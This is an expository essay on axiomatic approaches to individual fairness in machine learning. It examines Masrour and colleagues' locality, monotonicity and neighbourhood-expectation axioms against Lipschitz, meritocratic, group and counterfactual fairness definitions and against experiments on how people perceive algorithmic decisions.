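# Axioms for Individual Fairness Judgements in Machine Learning: Locality, Homogeneity and Comparison

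## Decisions, fairness definitions and what axioms can prove

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies whether automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place, treat people fairly. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes two notions of fairness as dominant. Group fairness compares statistics, such as acceptance rates, between groups like men and women. Individual fairness concerns how a rule treats particular people.

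A small body of work approaches individual fairness through axioms, which are conditions on fairness judgements precise enough that one can prove what follows from them. Researchers first write down the properties that any acceptable fairness formula should have, then work out which formulas have them. Economists and game theorists have long used this method on problems such as dividing a surplus. Machine learning has two main attempts to apply it to individual fairness, and they have different starting points.

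In *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective*, Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian (2020) state four axioms for how someone in a network of friends or colleagues judges a decision. They draw on equity theory, a theory in social psychology that people compare what they receive with what they think they should receive. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) start from existing definitions and ask what makes some of them definitions of *individual* fairness. Their answer is based on comparison between people and on small bodies of evidence. They do not cite the earlier paper, and their conditions apply to definitions of fairness rather than to a person's judgements.

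### Decisions, merits and judgements

Both projects begin with a decision rule h and a target outcome y. The rule assigns each person either a decision, accept (1) or reject (0), or a probability of acceptance. The target outcome is the one a person merits or would in fact have, such as being qualified (1) or not (0). Fairness questions arise largely because h and y can differ. For example, Masrour and colleagues took the 2,212 papers reviewed at ICLR 2020, a large machine-learning conference, and set y = 1 for papers whose average review rating cleared a threshold. The conference accepted 589 of the 706 papers above the threshold and 98 of the 1,506 below it.

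The target outcome y may be unreliable. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) imagine a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where there are more police, so y = 0 in such data means only that the person was not arrested. Any fairness definition that relies on y inherits this flaw.

A fairness perception function, which Masrour and colleagues write as f(v, h), takes a person v and a decision rule h and returns 1 if v judges the decision fair and 0 if v judges it unfair. A fairness criterion takes a whole population and a decision rule and returns a single verdict on the rule. (Ben-David and colleagues use the opposite code for their verdicts, 0 for fair and 1 for unfair.) Perceptions of the same rule can differ from person to person, and they need not match the criterion's verdict. A rule may pass a criterion while many of the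 people under it feel wronged, or fail one while everybody under it is content.

### Two definitions for individuals

The best-known individual definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, whose principle is that similar people should receive similar treatment. It presupposes a metric d, a measure of how far apart two people are for the task at hand. Similarity-based individual fairness then requires, for every pair of people x and x′,

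|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

so that their chances of acceptance differ by no more than a constant L times the distance between them. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues fix L at 1 and allow more than two possible outcomes, in which case the left-hand side becomes a distance between probability distributions. Probabilities matter here. If two people stand at distance zero, a rule that accepts one and rejects the other violates the condition, but a rule that tosses the same coin for each of them satisfies it.

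Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the metric d. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would supply it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They also acknowledged that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. Ben-David and colleagues object more bluntly that the definition "outsources" the problem of saying which decisions are fair to whoever chooses the metric.

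Meritocratic fairness replaces distance with an ordering by quality. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, developed it for algorithms that choose among applicants round after round while still learning how good each one is. With q(x) for a person's true expected quality, they require (with high probability, in every round) that

h(x) > h(x′) only if q(x) > q(x′)

so that one person has a better chance than another only if he or she is better qualified. An algorithm that cannot yet tell which of two applicants is better may not favour either.

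The usual paraphrase of this definition is weaker than the formula. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) states that a fair algorithm never gives a less qualified applicant a higher chance than a more qualified one, which leaves open how to treat equally qualified applicants. Under the formula, if q(x) = q(x′), neither applicant may have the higher chance, so their chances must be equal. Ben-David and colleagues give another version, in which a rule is unfair if x ranks below x′ and h(x′) ≤ h(x). Read literally, this would make it unfair to accept both of two applicants who differ in quality, which is presumably not what they intend.

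### Three definitions for groups

Let G stand for a person's group, A or B. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(h = 1 | G = A) = P(h = 1 | G = B)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to parity that Dwork and colleagues had raised. First, a rule can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same proportion of each group. This can easily happen when the decision-maker has little data on the second group. Second, if the share of qualified people differs between groups, parity rules out accepting exactly the qualified applicants.

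Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare only people with the same target outcome. Equalized odds requires

P(h = 1 | G = A, y = c) = P(h = 1 | G = B, y = c), for c = 0 and for c = 1

so that qualified people have the same acceptance rate in both groups, and so do unqualified people. Equal opportunity keeps the half of this that concerns the qualified:

P(h = 1 | G = A, y = 1) = P(h = 1 | G = B, y = 1)

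A lender meets equal opportunity if people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan regardless of their group. The condition does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. A perfectly accurate rule, with h = y for everybody, satisfies both definitions, and so does a rule that rejects everybody.

All three group definitions are oblivious in Hardt and colleagues' sense, meaning that one can check them using only the joint statistics of decision, group and (for the last two) target outcome, without knowing how the rule reached its decisions or who the individuals are. This makes them easy to audit, but Hardt and colleagues also proved that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that differ in their causes and possibly in what people would call fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria comparing two groups can certify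 a rule as fair. The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector, and each criterion as a measurement of that vector along one direction. A criterion counts as satisfied when its measurement is zero.

### A definition that needs a causal model

Counterfactual fairness does not fit neatly into either family. Kusner and colleagues call a rule counterfactually fair if a person's decision would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to the other group. For someone in group A with observed features x,

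P(h[G←A] = 1 | x, G = A) = P(h[G←B] = 1 | x, G = A)

where h[G←B] is the decision in a world in which this person's group is B. Computing it takes a causal model, a set of equations for which variables influence which. One first infers the person's unobserved background traits from what one has observed, then sets the group to B in the equations, and finally recomputes everything downstream, including the decision.

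Recomputing is the important step in counterfactual fairness, but summaries sometimes omit it. A recent survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), describes a counterfactually fair loan decision as one that stays the same if the applicant's race or gender differs and all other attributes remain constant. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on the group. In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If an insurer set prices by car colour alone, changing a customer's race but keeping the car red would not change the price, so the rule would pass under the survey's definition. In the causal model, changing the customer's race also changes the probability that the car is red, and therefore the price,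 so the rule fails. The simplest way to satisfy Kusner and colleagues' definition is to use only variables that the group does not influence.

Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition is individual-level. In one respect it is more individual than the other two, because it compares a person with a counterfactual version of that person instead of with someone else.

### Three grades of axiomatic result

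An axiomatic study can prove roughly three grades of result about its axioms, and the grade affects how much one may conclude from the study.

The weakest result is that some rule satisfies all the axioms, where a "rule" can be any formula under study, including a perception function. To prove this, one presents such a rule and checks each axiom in turn. The proof shows that the axioms are consistent, which is useful because plausible demands can contradict each other. For instance, Hardt and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a risk score calibrated within each group, so that a score of 70 per cent means a 70 per cent frequency in both groups, will not in general meet a condition equivalent to equalized odds. But the proof shows little beyond consistency, because the rule may be trivial. Dwork and colleagues observe that giving everybody the same lottery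 always satisfies their Lipschitz condition.

The next grade is independence, meaning that no axiom follows from the others. To prove it, one finds, for each axiom, a rule that violates it but satisfies all the others. Without such a proof, one of the axioms might be redundant. Thomson (2001) treats independence as a regular topic in his user's guide to the method, *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*.

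The strongest of the three is a characterisation, a proof that one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies the axioms and that no other does. Only with this proof does someone who accepts the axioms also have to accept a particular formula. Uniqueness and independence must be proved separately, because a list of axioms that singles out one rule may still include an axiom that isn't needed to do so.

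Machine learning does have characterisations. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, study rules that explain a model's prediction by dividing it among the input features. One of their axioms, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Another requires a zero share for any feature that never changes the prediction. The first does not imply the second, since the plain average of two older rules meets efficiency but typically gives a share to features that never change the prediction. Hiraki and colleagues add three more axioms and prove that, with four or more features, only their rule satisfies all five. The uniqueness proof does not cover exactly three features, because SHAP, the standard method in the field, also satisfies all five axioms in that case. For fairness between groups, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) adapts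 a bargaining theorem from 1975 to show that four axioms single out one way of balancing the interests of two groups.

Machine-learning work on individual perceptions of fairness has reached the weakest kind of axiomatic result, a proof that a proposed function satisfies a set of axioms. Masrour and colleagues prove that their perception function satisfies their four axioms, but they do not prove that the axioms are independent or that no other function satisfies them. Ben-David and colleagues instead aim to delimit a class of criteria, and they present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a fairness notion.

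### Six applicants in a chain

All these conditions can be compared on one small example, which resembles a toy network of college applicants in Masrour and colleagues' paper. Six equally qualified people apply for places. They form a chain in which each person knows only those directly beside them. The decision rule accepts a2 and b3.

| Applicant | Group | Qualified (y) | Decision (h) | Knows |
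| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | A | 1 | 0 | a2 |
| a2 | A | 1 | 1 | a1, a3 |
| a3 | A | 1 | 0 | a2, b1 |
| b1 | B | 1 | 0 | a3, b2 |
| b2 | B | 1 | 0 | b1, b3 |
| b3 | B | 1 | 1 | b2 |

Each group has an acceptance rate of one third, so demographic parity holds. Everyone is qualified, so equal opportunity compares the same two rates and also holds. Equalized odds holds too, because it only adds a condition on unqualified applicants, and there are none.

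However, the rule violates similarity-based fairness if the metric measures only qualification, because all six applicants are then at distance zero from each other and any difference between their decisions is a violation. The rule also violates the meritocratic formula, although it satisfies the looser wording, since no applicant is less qualified than another. A lottery that gave each applicant a one-in-three chance would satisfy both individual definitions, even if the draw happened to produce exactly this table.

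The table is not enough to determine counterfactual fairness, because different procedures could have produced the same six rows. An official may have drawn two names from a hat, in which case group membership played no part, or may have used a harsher test for group B than for group A, with the equal rates a coincidence.

None of these definitions uses the last column. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises traditional fairness research for treating people as isolated data points when networks of mutual influence connect them. In the chain, the rule rejected four applicants who were as good as the two it accepted. The rule satisfies the group definitions, and where it violates an individual definition, it does so equally for all four. But a1 knows one person, who was accepted, while b1 knows two, both of whom were rejected. Which of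 the four has reason to complain?

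## Locality, or judging by the people one can see

Under the first axiom of Masrour and colleagues, called locality, decisions about the people a1 and b1 know may affect how those two applicants judge the rule, but decisions about people they don't know may not. For a person v with neighbourhood N(v), and any two decision rules h and h′, the axiom is:

if h(v) = h′(v), and h(u) = h′(u) for every u in N(v), then f(v, h) = f(v, h′)

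If two rules treat a person and the person's whole neighbourhood identically, the person judges both rules the same way, however they treat everyone else. Suppose a second rule differs from the original only in rejecting b3. Applicant b1, who does not know b3, must judge the two rules alike, but applicant b2, who knows b3, may judge them differently.

Masrour and colleagues define the neighbourhood by a radius δ. Let A be the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two people have a direct link and a 0 everywhere else. The entries of its k-th power, Aᵏ, count the routes of exactly k links between two people. Then

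N(v) = {u : Aᵏ(u, v) > 0 for some k ≤ δ}

At radius 1, b1's neighbourhood is a3 and b2, and radius 2 adds a2 and b3. Read literally, the formula also includes b1 at radius 2, because one can follow a link to b2 and back. This doesn't affect locality, which already holds v's own decision fixed, but it would distort any average over N(v), so the sensible reading leaves v out.

Locality is a substantive claim about what people take into account when they judge a decision, but it does not determine whether b1 finds the rejection fair. For example, a function that returns "fair" for every decision satisfies locality. The axiom is also redundant, since it follows from another of the four.

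### Reference groups

The claim has its roots in equity theory. Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, described work as an exchange in which people bring inputs, such as effort, skill and seniority, and receive outcomes, such as pay and status. In a 1965 chapter, *Inequity in Social Exchange*, Adams gave a formula. Inequity exists for a person p who compares himself with another person a whenever

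O(p) / I(p) ≠ O(a) / I(a)

where O and I are weighted sums of outcomes and inputs, all of them as p perceives them. Perceptions of what counts as an input can differ. Adams reports that Paris-born bank clerks resented earning the same as provincial colleagues for identical work, because they considered a Parisian upbringing an input that deserved a return.

A reference group is the person or group with whom someone compares themselves. Masrour and colleagues identify it with the neighbourhood N(v), which is narrower than Adams's concept. His examples include co-workers, relatives and neighbours, but also "an industry-wide pattern". A factory's only punch-press operator may judge his pay by what he believes operators earn elsewhere in the region.

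Some of the evidence that Adams collected fits locality well. A 1958 study by Sayles found that foundry workers often pressed their demands aggressively when the foundry was part of a larger plant, but were fairly inactive when the plant was only a foundry. They did the same work in both places but had different people around to compare themselves with. Other evidence does not fit. Wartime surveys found that unpromoted men in the US Army Air Corps felt unjustly treated because promotion was common there, while military policemen, whose branch rarely promoted anyone, did not. These men were comparing themselves with the promotion rate for their whole branch, which is the kind of information that locality excludes.

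Adams left open how people choose a reference group. He assumed that the group would be comparable to them in at least one respect and would usually consist of co-workers, but said even this needed checking. He thought people could also compare themselves with their own past, such as a job they held six months earlier. Newcastle University's *Equity Theory*, an overview of later research, adds comparisons with a "generalised other", such as a company's bonus targets. A link between two applicants cannot represent either of these comparisons.

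### Reading the statistics

Suppose a university rejects an applicant and her three friends, then publishes its admissions figures. In one version, it accepted nobody this year. In another, it accepted 90 per cent of the applicants with her grades. The decisions about her and her friends are the same in both versions, so by locality her judgement must be the same too. This is hard to believe if she has read the figures, because the 90 per cent acceptance rate would give her good reason to wonder whether the university was biased against her and her friends.

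Locality also excludes group statistics. Suppose the university accepted only men, and the applicant and her friends are women. Under locality, neither that fact nor a newspaper story about a stranger with worse grades who got in can change her judgement.

Her judgement cannot depend on how the university reached its decisions either. This follows from the definition of a perception function, which takes only the decisions as input, rather than from locality. Locality compares two rules on one fixed population, so it restricts the influence of decisions about strangers but not the influence of their qualifications. A person could be harder to satisfy in a population full of qualified people without violating the axiom.

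One can defend locality as a description of somebody who has not seen the figures. Masrour and colleagues call the view their function gives "local, albeit myopic". The axiom is then an assumption about what people know, and it stops being plausible when an institution publishes its acceptance rates. One could enlarge the neighbourhood to include everyone the figures cover, but if N(v) is the whole population, two rules that agree on v and N(v) are the same rule, and the axiom is trivially true. Locality therefore has content only to the extent that people do not know, or do not care, what happened to others.

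### Who is linked to whom

The axiom takes the network as given, so the modeller has to decide who belongs in whose neighbourhood. In their study of ICLR 2020, Masrour and colleagues treated each paper as a node and linked two papers if they shared an author or if their authors had collaborated before. This produced 36,097 links, or about 33 neighbours per paper. (They give an average of 16, which seems to count each link for only one of the two papers it joins.)

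Co-authorship is a reasonable guess at whose results an author hears about. However, the conference posts its reviews and decisions on a public website, where Masrour and colleagues got their data, so any author could have looked up any paper. If an author's neighbourhood is everyone whose outcomes they can see, it was the entire conference. The co-author network makes sense only as a model of whose results authors pay attention to, and nobody asked authors whose results they follow.

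The choice matters because a neighbourhood can be a very unrepresentative sample. Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, analyses a perception function that compares a person's outcome with the average outcome of all neighbours, qualified or not. One source of distortion is that well-connected people appear in many neighbourhoods. Suppose that one accepted applicant knows nine rejected ones, who know nobody else. The acceptance rate is 10 per cent, but nine of the ten applicants see a neighbourhood in which everyone got in. In general, if one picks a link at random and then one of its two ends, the expected acceptance rate there exceeds the overall rate by

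Cov(d, h) / mean(d)

where d is the number of links a person has. In the example this gives 50 per cent instead of 10. Charpentier also equates this figure with the average, across people, of the acceptance rate in their neighbourhoods, but the two can differ. Here the average across people is 90 per cent.

Homophily, the tendency of people to know others like themselves, also distorts what each person sees. If two groups are equal in size and links are three times as likely within a group as between groups, about three quarters of a person's neighbours come from the same group. Suppose the rule accepts 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, for an overall rate of 30 per cent. Members of A then see an average acceptance rate of 35 per cent among their neighbours, while members of B see 25 per cent. Widening the radius brings the rate each person sees closer to the overall rate,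 but the modeller also has to choose the radius.

### Near in the network and near in merit

"Local" has another meaning in work on individual fairness, which is easy to confuse with this one. The Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues is global, in that it applies to every pair of people, however dissimilar. A local version requires

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) only when d(x, x′) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold beyond which two people no longer count as comparable. Suppose that exam scores measure distance, L is 0.01 per point and τ is 10 points. If some applicants scored between 50 and 60, the others scored between 80 and 90, and nobody scored in between, then the local condition lets the rule reject everyone in the lower cluster and accept everyone in the upper one. Under the global condition, the chances of applicants with 60 and 80 points may differ by at most 0.2. When there is no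 such gap in the population, the local condition has some force at a distance too, because the permitted differences add up along a chain of near neighbours. And once τ reaches 1/L, which is 100 points here, the two conditions are equivalent, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Locality in Masrour and colleagues' sense limits the information on which a person judges, whereas the local Lipschitz condition limits which pairs of people a decision rule has to treat alike. An auditor with the full data can check that condition even if none of those people have met. Applicants a1 and b3 are strangers, so b3's place cannot affect a1's perception at radius 1. But if the metric measures only qualification, the difference between the decisions they received violates even the local condition.

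### Comparing each prediction with its neighbours

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, bring the two ideas close together. They connect people who are similar rather than people who know each other, and then give each person i a score:

score(i) = |h(i) − Σⱼ P(i, j) · h(j)|

Here h is a model's prediction, which may be a probability or a quantity such as a salary. The weights P(i, j) are zero for anyone further than τ from person i, shrink with distance for everyone else, and add up to 1. A high score means a person's prediction differs a lot from those of similar people. If the connections are fixed, the score depends only on the predictions for the person and their neighbours, so it satisfies locality, with neighbours defined by similarity rather than acquaintance.

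If a model meets the local Lipschitz condition, no score can exceed L · τ, because the difference between a prediction and a weighted average is the weighted average of the individual differences, and each of these is at most L · τ. The converse fails because differences in opposite directions cancel. Zhao and Ng give the example of a person with a prediction of 0.5 whose two neighbours have 0 and 1. The neighbours average 0.5, so the score is zero, even though the person differs from each by 0.5. If the predictions are chances of getting a loan, this person has an obvious complaint about the neighbour with 1, which the score does not reflect. With neighbours at 0.2 and 0.9, the score is 0.05, although the average difference is 0.35.

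Zhao and Ng tested the method on seven datasets of 432 to 46,447 people by adding a penalty for high scores to the model's training. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the strongest penalty reduced the average score from 0.075 to 0.014 with almost no loss in the model's ability to rank people. The average difference between the predictions for two comparable people fell proportionally much less, from 0.262 to 0.197. Cancellation cannot explain this improvement, but it is much smaller than the score alone would suggest. On COMPAS, where the task is to predict reoffending, the penalty reduced the model's ranking ability more. The probability that it ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 0.67 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5.

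On the Adult dataset, the method did only slightly better than the usual penalty on differences between pairs. When about 18 per cent of people had scores above 0.005 under either method, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on high earners and on low earners) was 0.737 for the method and 0.735 for the usual penalty. Zhao and Ng do not claim that their method is better in every case.

As with the co-author network, the scores depend heavily on how the modeller draws the connections. Zhao and Ng first remove the directions in the data along which the average members of protected groups differ, then measure distance in what remains. In their main experiments, the nearest possible neighbour gets only about 2.5 per cent more weight than one at the threshold, so the "similarity-weighted" average is almost a plain one. Each person also counts as their own neighbour, so somebody with one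 other neighbour scores only about half the difference between the two, and somebody with no others scores zero. Zhao and Ng caution against reading that zero as evidence of fairness. In WHAS, a set of 481 patient records, at least a quarter of the people tested had no other neighbours. Widening the threshold on Adult from 4.7 to 6.8 raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.22.

A low score can also mean that a model treats a whole neighbourhood equally badly, much as b1 sees only rejections. Which people count as inconsistently treated depends on the measure. Zhao and Ng compared their scores with an earlier measure by Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, which uses yes-or-no decisions and a fixed number of nearest neighbours. On Adult, before any penalty, the two measures' rankings of individuals had a correlation of about 0.26. On COMPAS it was about −0.04, so the rankings were practically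 unrelated.

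## How one's own outcome and other people's outcomes move the judgement

Locality limits whose outcomes can affect a person's judgement, but not the direction of the effect. For example, it allows a function under which b1 accepts a rejection only when a3 and b2 both get in. Masrour and colleagues add two axioms about direction, one for a person's own outcome and one for the neighbours' outcomes.

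The monotonicity axiom is:

if h(v) < h′(v), and h(u) = h′(u) for every u in N(v), then f(v, h) ≤ f(v, h′)

If a person's own outcome improves while the neighbours' outcomes stay the same, perceived fairness never falls. Masrour and colleagues give the example of a conference that first rejects a paper and then accepts it. They expect the author to find the acceptance fairer than the rejection, or at least as fair.

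The neighbourhood expectation axiom holds the person's own decision fixed instead:

if h(v) = h′(v), and h(u) ≤ h′(u) for every u in N(v), then f(v, h) ≥ f(v, h′)

If the neighbours' outcomes improve, perceived fairness never rises. The reasoning is that people who see more of their reference group succeed will expect to succeed themselves, and so will be less willing to accept a rejection as fair.

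### What the axioms rule out

Neither axiom requires a judgement to change, so a person who finds every decision fair, or every decision unfair, satisfies both. Because decisions and judgements are both 0 or 1, monotonicity excludes only one pattern, in which a person would call her rejection fair but her acceptance unfair when other people's outcomes are the same.

In the chain of six applicants, b1 and both of b1's neighbours are rejected. If a second rule also accepts b2, b1 may keep the same judgement or switch from "fair" to "unfair", but may not switch from "unfair" to "fair". The axiom concerns one person's judgements of two rules, so it does not imply that a1, whose only acquaintance got in, feels worse treated than b1. A conclusion about two different people requires a further assumption about how their judgements are related. Masrour and colleagues motivate their approach by comparing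 two rejected students with similar qualifications, one of whom saw all their friends get in.

The neighbourhood expectation axiom makes locality redundant. If h and h′ agree on v and all of v's neighbours, then h(u) ≤ h′(u) and h′(u) ≤ h(u) for every neighbour u. The axiom then applies in both directions, so f(v, h) ≥ f(v, h′) and f(v, h′) ≥ f(v, h), and the two judgements are equal.

If a university doubles its places and accepts v along with all of v's friends, neither axiom applies, since each holds fixed something that has changed. But when v gains and a neighbour loses, the axioms combine. Suppose v and u are neighbours, u is better qualified, and there is one place. Compare three rules that differ only in how they treat these two:

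1. u gets the place.
2. Nobody gets the place.
3. v gets the place.

From the first rule to the second, v's neighbour does worse, so the fairness v perceives cannot fall. From the second to the third, v does better, so it again cannot fall. Therefore, if v considers it fair for u to get the place, v must also consider it fair to get the place instead of u, however large the gap in their qualifications. Meritocratic fairness, by contrast, forbids the third rule.

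### Decisions in one's own favour

An applicant who knows that her friend is much better qualified could violate this by finding the friend's success fair and her own unfair. Equity theory allows for this judgement, because inequity in Adams's sense can also be in one's own favour.

The perception function that Masrour and colleagues propose is stricter than their axiom here. It is

f(v, h) = 1 if E[h(v)] ≤ h(v), and 0 otherwise

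where E[h(v)] is the outcome that v expects, which in their main version is an average of neighbours' outcomes. An average of zeros and ones cannot exceed 1, so under this function nobody whom the rule accepts ever finds the decision unfair. Monotonicity alone would allow an accepted applicant to object, as long as she would also have objected to a rejection. Somebody who opposes any use of algorithms in admissions would fit that description.

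The experiments on algorithms suggest that beneficiaries who object are not typical. In early 2019, for *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told the workers about an algorithm for awarding the "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Participants said whether they expected to pass, entered their worker ID, and received a random result that they believed came from the algorithm.

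Among the 579 people in the analysis, those who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who passed. The experiment also varied the algorithm's error rates that participants saw. Some saw rates of about 6 per cent for every group, while others saw 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women, with similar gaps by race and age. Seeing unequal error rates lowered the rating by 0.41 points, less than half the effect of failing.

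Participants who failed may have given lower fairness ratings partly because they thought the algorithm was inaccurate, and not only out of self-interest. Two of the six questions averaged into the fairness score asked whether the process would lead to great hiring decisions and whether it would make mistakes. A worker who is confident of deserving the qualification but fails has some reason to think the algorithm is inaccurate. Most participants (426 of the 579) had expected to pass. But the 153 who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did fail, and inferred inaccuracy doesn't explain their ratings as well.

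Later experiments had similar results. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) come closer to the comparison in the axiom, because each participant experienced both good and bad outcomes. They told 929 adults in Germany that an AI system would divide resources among them and 40 other people in four scenarios: tasks at work, working-time models, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants stated their preferences and got what they wanted in half of the scenarios, chosen at random. A favourable outcome raised their rating of the outcome's fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale. It also raised their rating of the procedure's fairness by 0.83 points, while the amount of explanation they received about the procedure had no overall effect. The participants knew that the allocations were hypothetical.

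*AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) studied how 329 students reacted to the allocation of topics in 39 university courses, where the stakes were real but modest. The same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course, but lecturers told students in some courses that they had done it themselves and students in others that an AI had. They also told students in some courses, but not others, that the process was fair. Neither message affected the students' fairness ratings, whereas students who were happier with their topics gave much higher ratings. This last result is only a correlation. The students rated how favourable their topics were after the allocation, and those who felt unfairly treated may have rated their topics lower as a result.

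Participants in these studies never see a better-qualified person who lost out. *When AI is fairer than humans* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) comes closer to that case. In three experiments with 1,880 participants in the United States, a human or an AI made a financial decision that benefited the participant, harmed the participant or did neither. In the first two experiments, participants considered decision-makers fairer when an unfair decision benefited the participants themselves than when decisions benefited others. In the third, they considered a decision-maker who made an unfair decision in their favour fairer than one who made a fair decision at their expense. On average, then, people behave much as the axioms imply for v.

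The size of the effect depends on who decides, which a function of decisions alone cannot represent. Miazek and Bocian found a weaker bias towards one's own interest when the decision-maker was an AI. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments, with 2,794 participants, in which unfavourable decisions seemed fairer when they came from an AI than from a human. HKUST's *Bad News Seems Fairer When It Comes From AI* (2026) explains that participants imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, with a bonus or promotion at stake. They found favourable decisions fair whoever made them. The study of course topics found no such interaction between outcome and decision-maker, perhaps because choosing a seminar topic is less personal than an accusation. A smaller effect in the same direction is still consistent with monotonicity.

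Favouring a person's group is different from favouring the person. Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, asked participants to imagine applying for a loan from a bank whose algorithm was unbiased, favoured men or favoured married people. She expected women to rate the algorithm that favoured men as less fair than men did, but found a gender gap only for the unbiased algorithm. This is weak evidence, because only 47 per cent of participants in the relevant condition of the first experiment correctly identified men as the favoured group, and 29 per cent thought it was women. Participants also received no individual decisions, so the experiment doesn't test monotonicity. It does suggest that one cannot simply replace "my outcome" in the axiom with "my group's outcome".

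There is good evidence that monotonicity holds on average, because favourable outcomes raised perceived fairness in studies that randomised the outcome. But the axiom applies to every person, and the average rating can rise by a full point even if a minority's ratings fall. Finding that minority would require asking the same people about both outcomes of the same decision and counting those who call the rejection fair and the acceptance unfair. This response is most likely among people who know that they got something another person had earned.

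### What neighbours' success does to expectations

The neighbourhood expectation axiom depends on a premise built into Masrour and colleagues' function, that E[h(v)] never falls when neighbours do better. But "expect" can mean either to predict an outcome or to think one is owed it. Equity theory is about the second, while an average of friends' results looks more like the first, and the two can easily differ. If a committee has rejected everyone from an applicant's town for years, she may confidently predict her own rejection and still think it unfair.

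Long experience may also shape what people regard as normal. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Roth and Wohlfart, which found that people who grew up in times of greater income inequality are less likely to consider today's income distribution unfair. If that carries over to other decisions, two people with identical neighbours could have quite different expectations.

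There is little direct evidence that higher expectations make people harder to satisfy. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, workers who expected to pass gave ratings 0.68 points *higher* than those who expected to fail, after adjusting for the actual result. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because the experiment did not randomise expectations, and confident workers may think better of such algorithms anyway. The estimate also pools people who passed with people who failed, while the premise is about people who were disappointed.

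The stated reasoning also has a gap: it explains why a rejected person would be less content when neighbours succeed, but the axiom covers accepted people as well. In the chain, the rule accepts a2 and rejects both of a2's friends, who are equally qualified. Suppose a2 finds this unfair. If a second rule accepts all three, a2's complaint disappears and one would expect a2 to call that rule fair, but the axiom forbids this. Restricting the axiom to rejected people could fix the problem, but it would then no longer imply locality for accepted people.

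Differences in merit are a problem for the axiom even when the person judging was rejected. An unqualified applicant who sees a university reject both her and a brilliant friend might conclude that the university chooses arbitrarily and never properly considered her application. If it had accepted the friend, she might have found her own rejection fair. Under the axiom, the friend's acceptance can make her judgement less favourable or leave it unchanged, but cannot improve it. Masrour and colleagues' own function leaves it unchanged, because it compares people only with neighbours who have the same target outcome y.

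The economist Albert Hirschman described another exception in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (1973). A driver is stuck in a tunnel with two lanes of traffic going the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the driver feels better, although his own lane is still stationary, because he takes it as a sign that his turn will come soon. Hirschman called this the tunnel effect. If only the other lane keeps moving, the effect wears off, and the driver begins to suspect foul play and becomes angry. Hirschman used the analogy to explain why people in a developing economy may tolerate rising inequality for a while. He thought the effect would be weak where the poor did not see the people getting ahead as similar to themselves.

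In the tunnel effect, the neighbour's success does raise the driver's expectations, as the premise says, but they are expectations about what will happen next, so he is not yet disappointed. The axiom cannot represent this because h gives each person one decision and there is no later round. That is reasonable for a final decision, but less so for a university with a waiting list or a conference whose rejected authors can resubmit elsewhere. Hirschman's driver is hopeful, which is not the same as judging the situation fair, though his later suspicion of foul play is clearly a judgement about fairness.

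### Field experiments on pay

The best experiments on comparison with peers come from labour economics. They mainly measure satisfaction, job search and effort, so they give only indirect evidence about perceived fairness. A worker can be unhappy with a salary she considers fair, or work hard for an employer she considers unfair.

Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed every university employee's pay, and later surveyed these employees and others they had not told. The information made people who earned less than the median for their department and occupation less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and more likely to look for a new job. It did not make people above the median more satisfied. The axiom allows this asymmetry because a judgement may stay the same when neighbours turn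 out to be doing worse than one thought.

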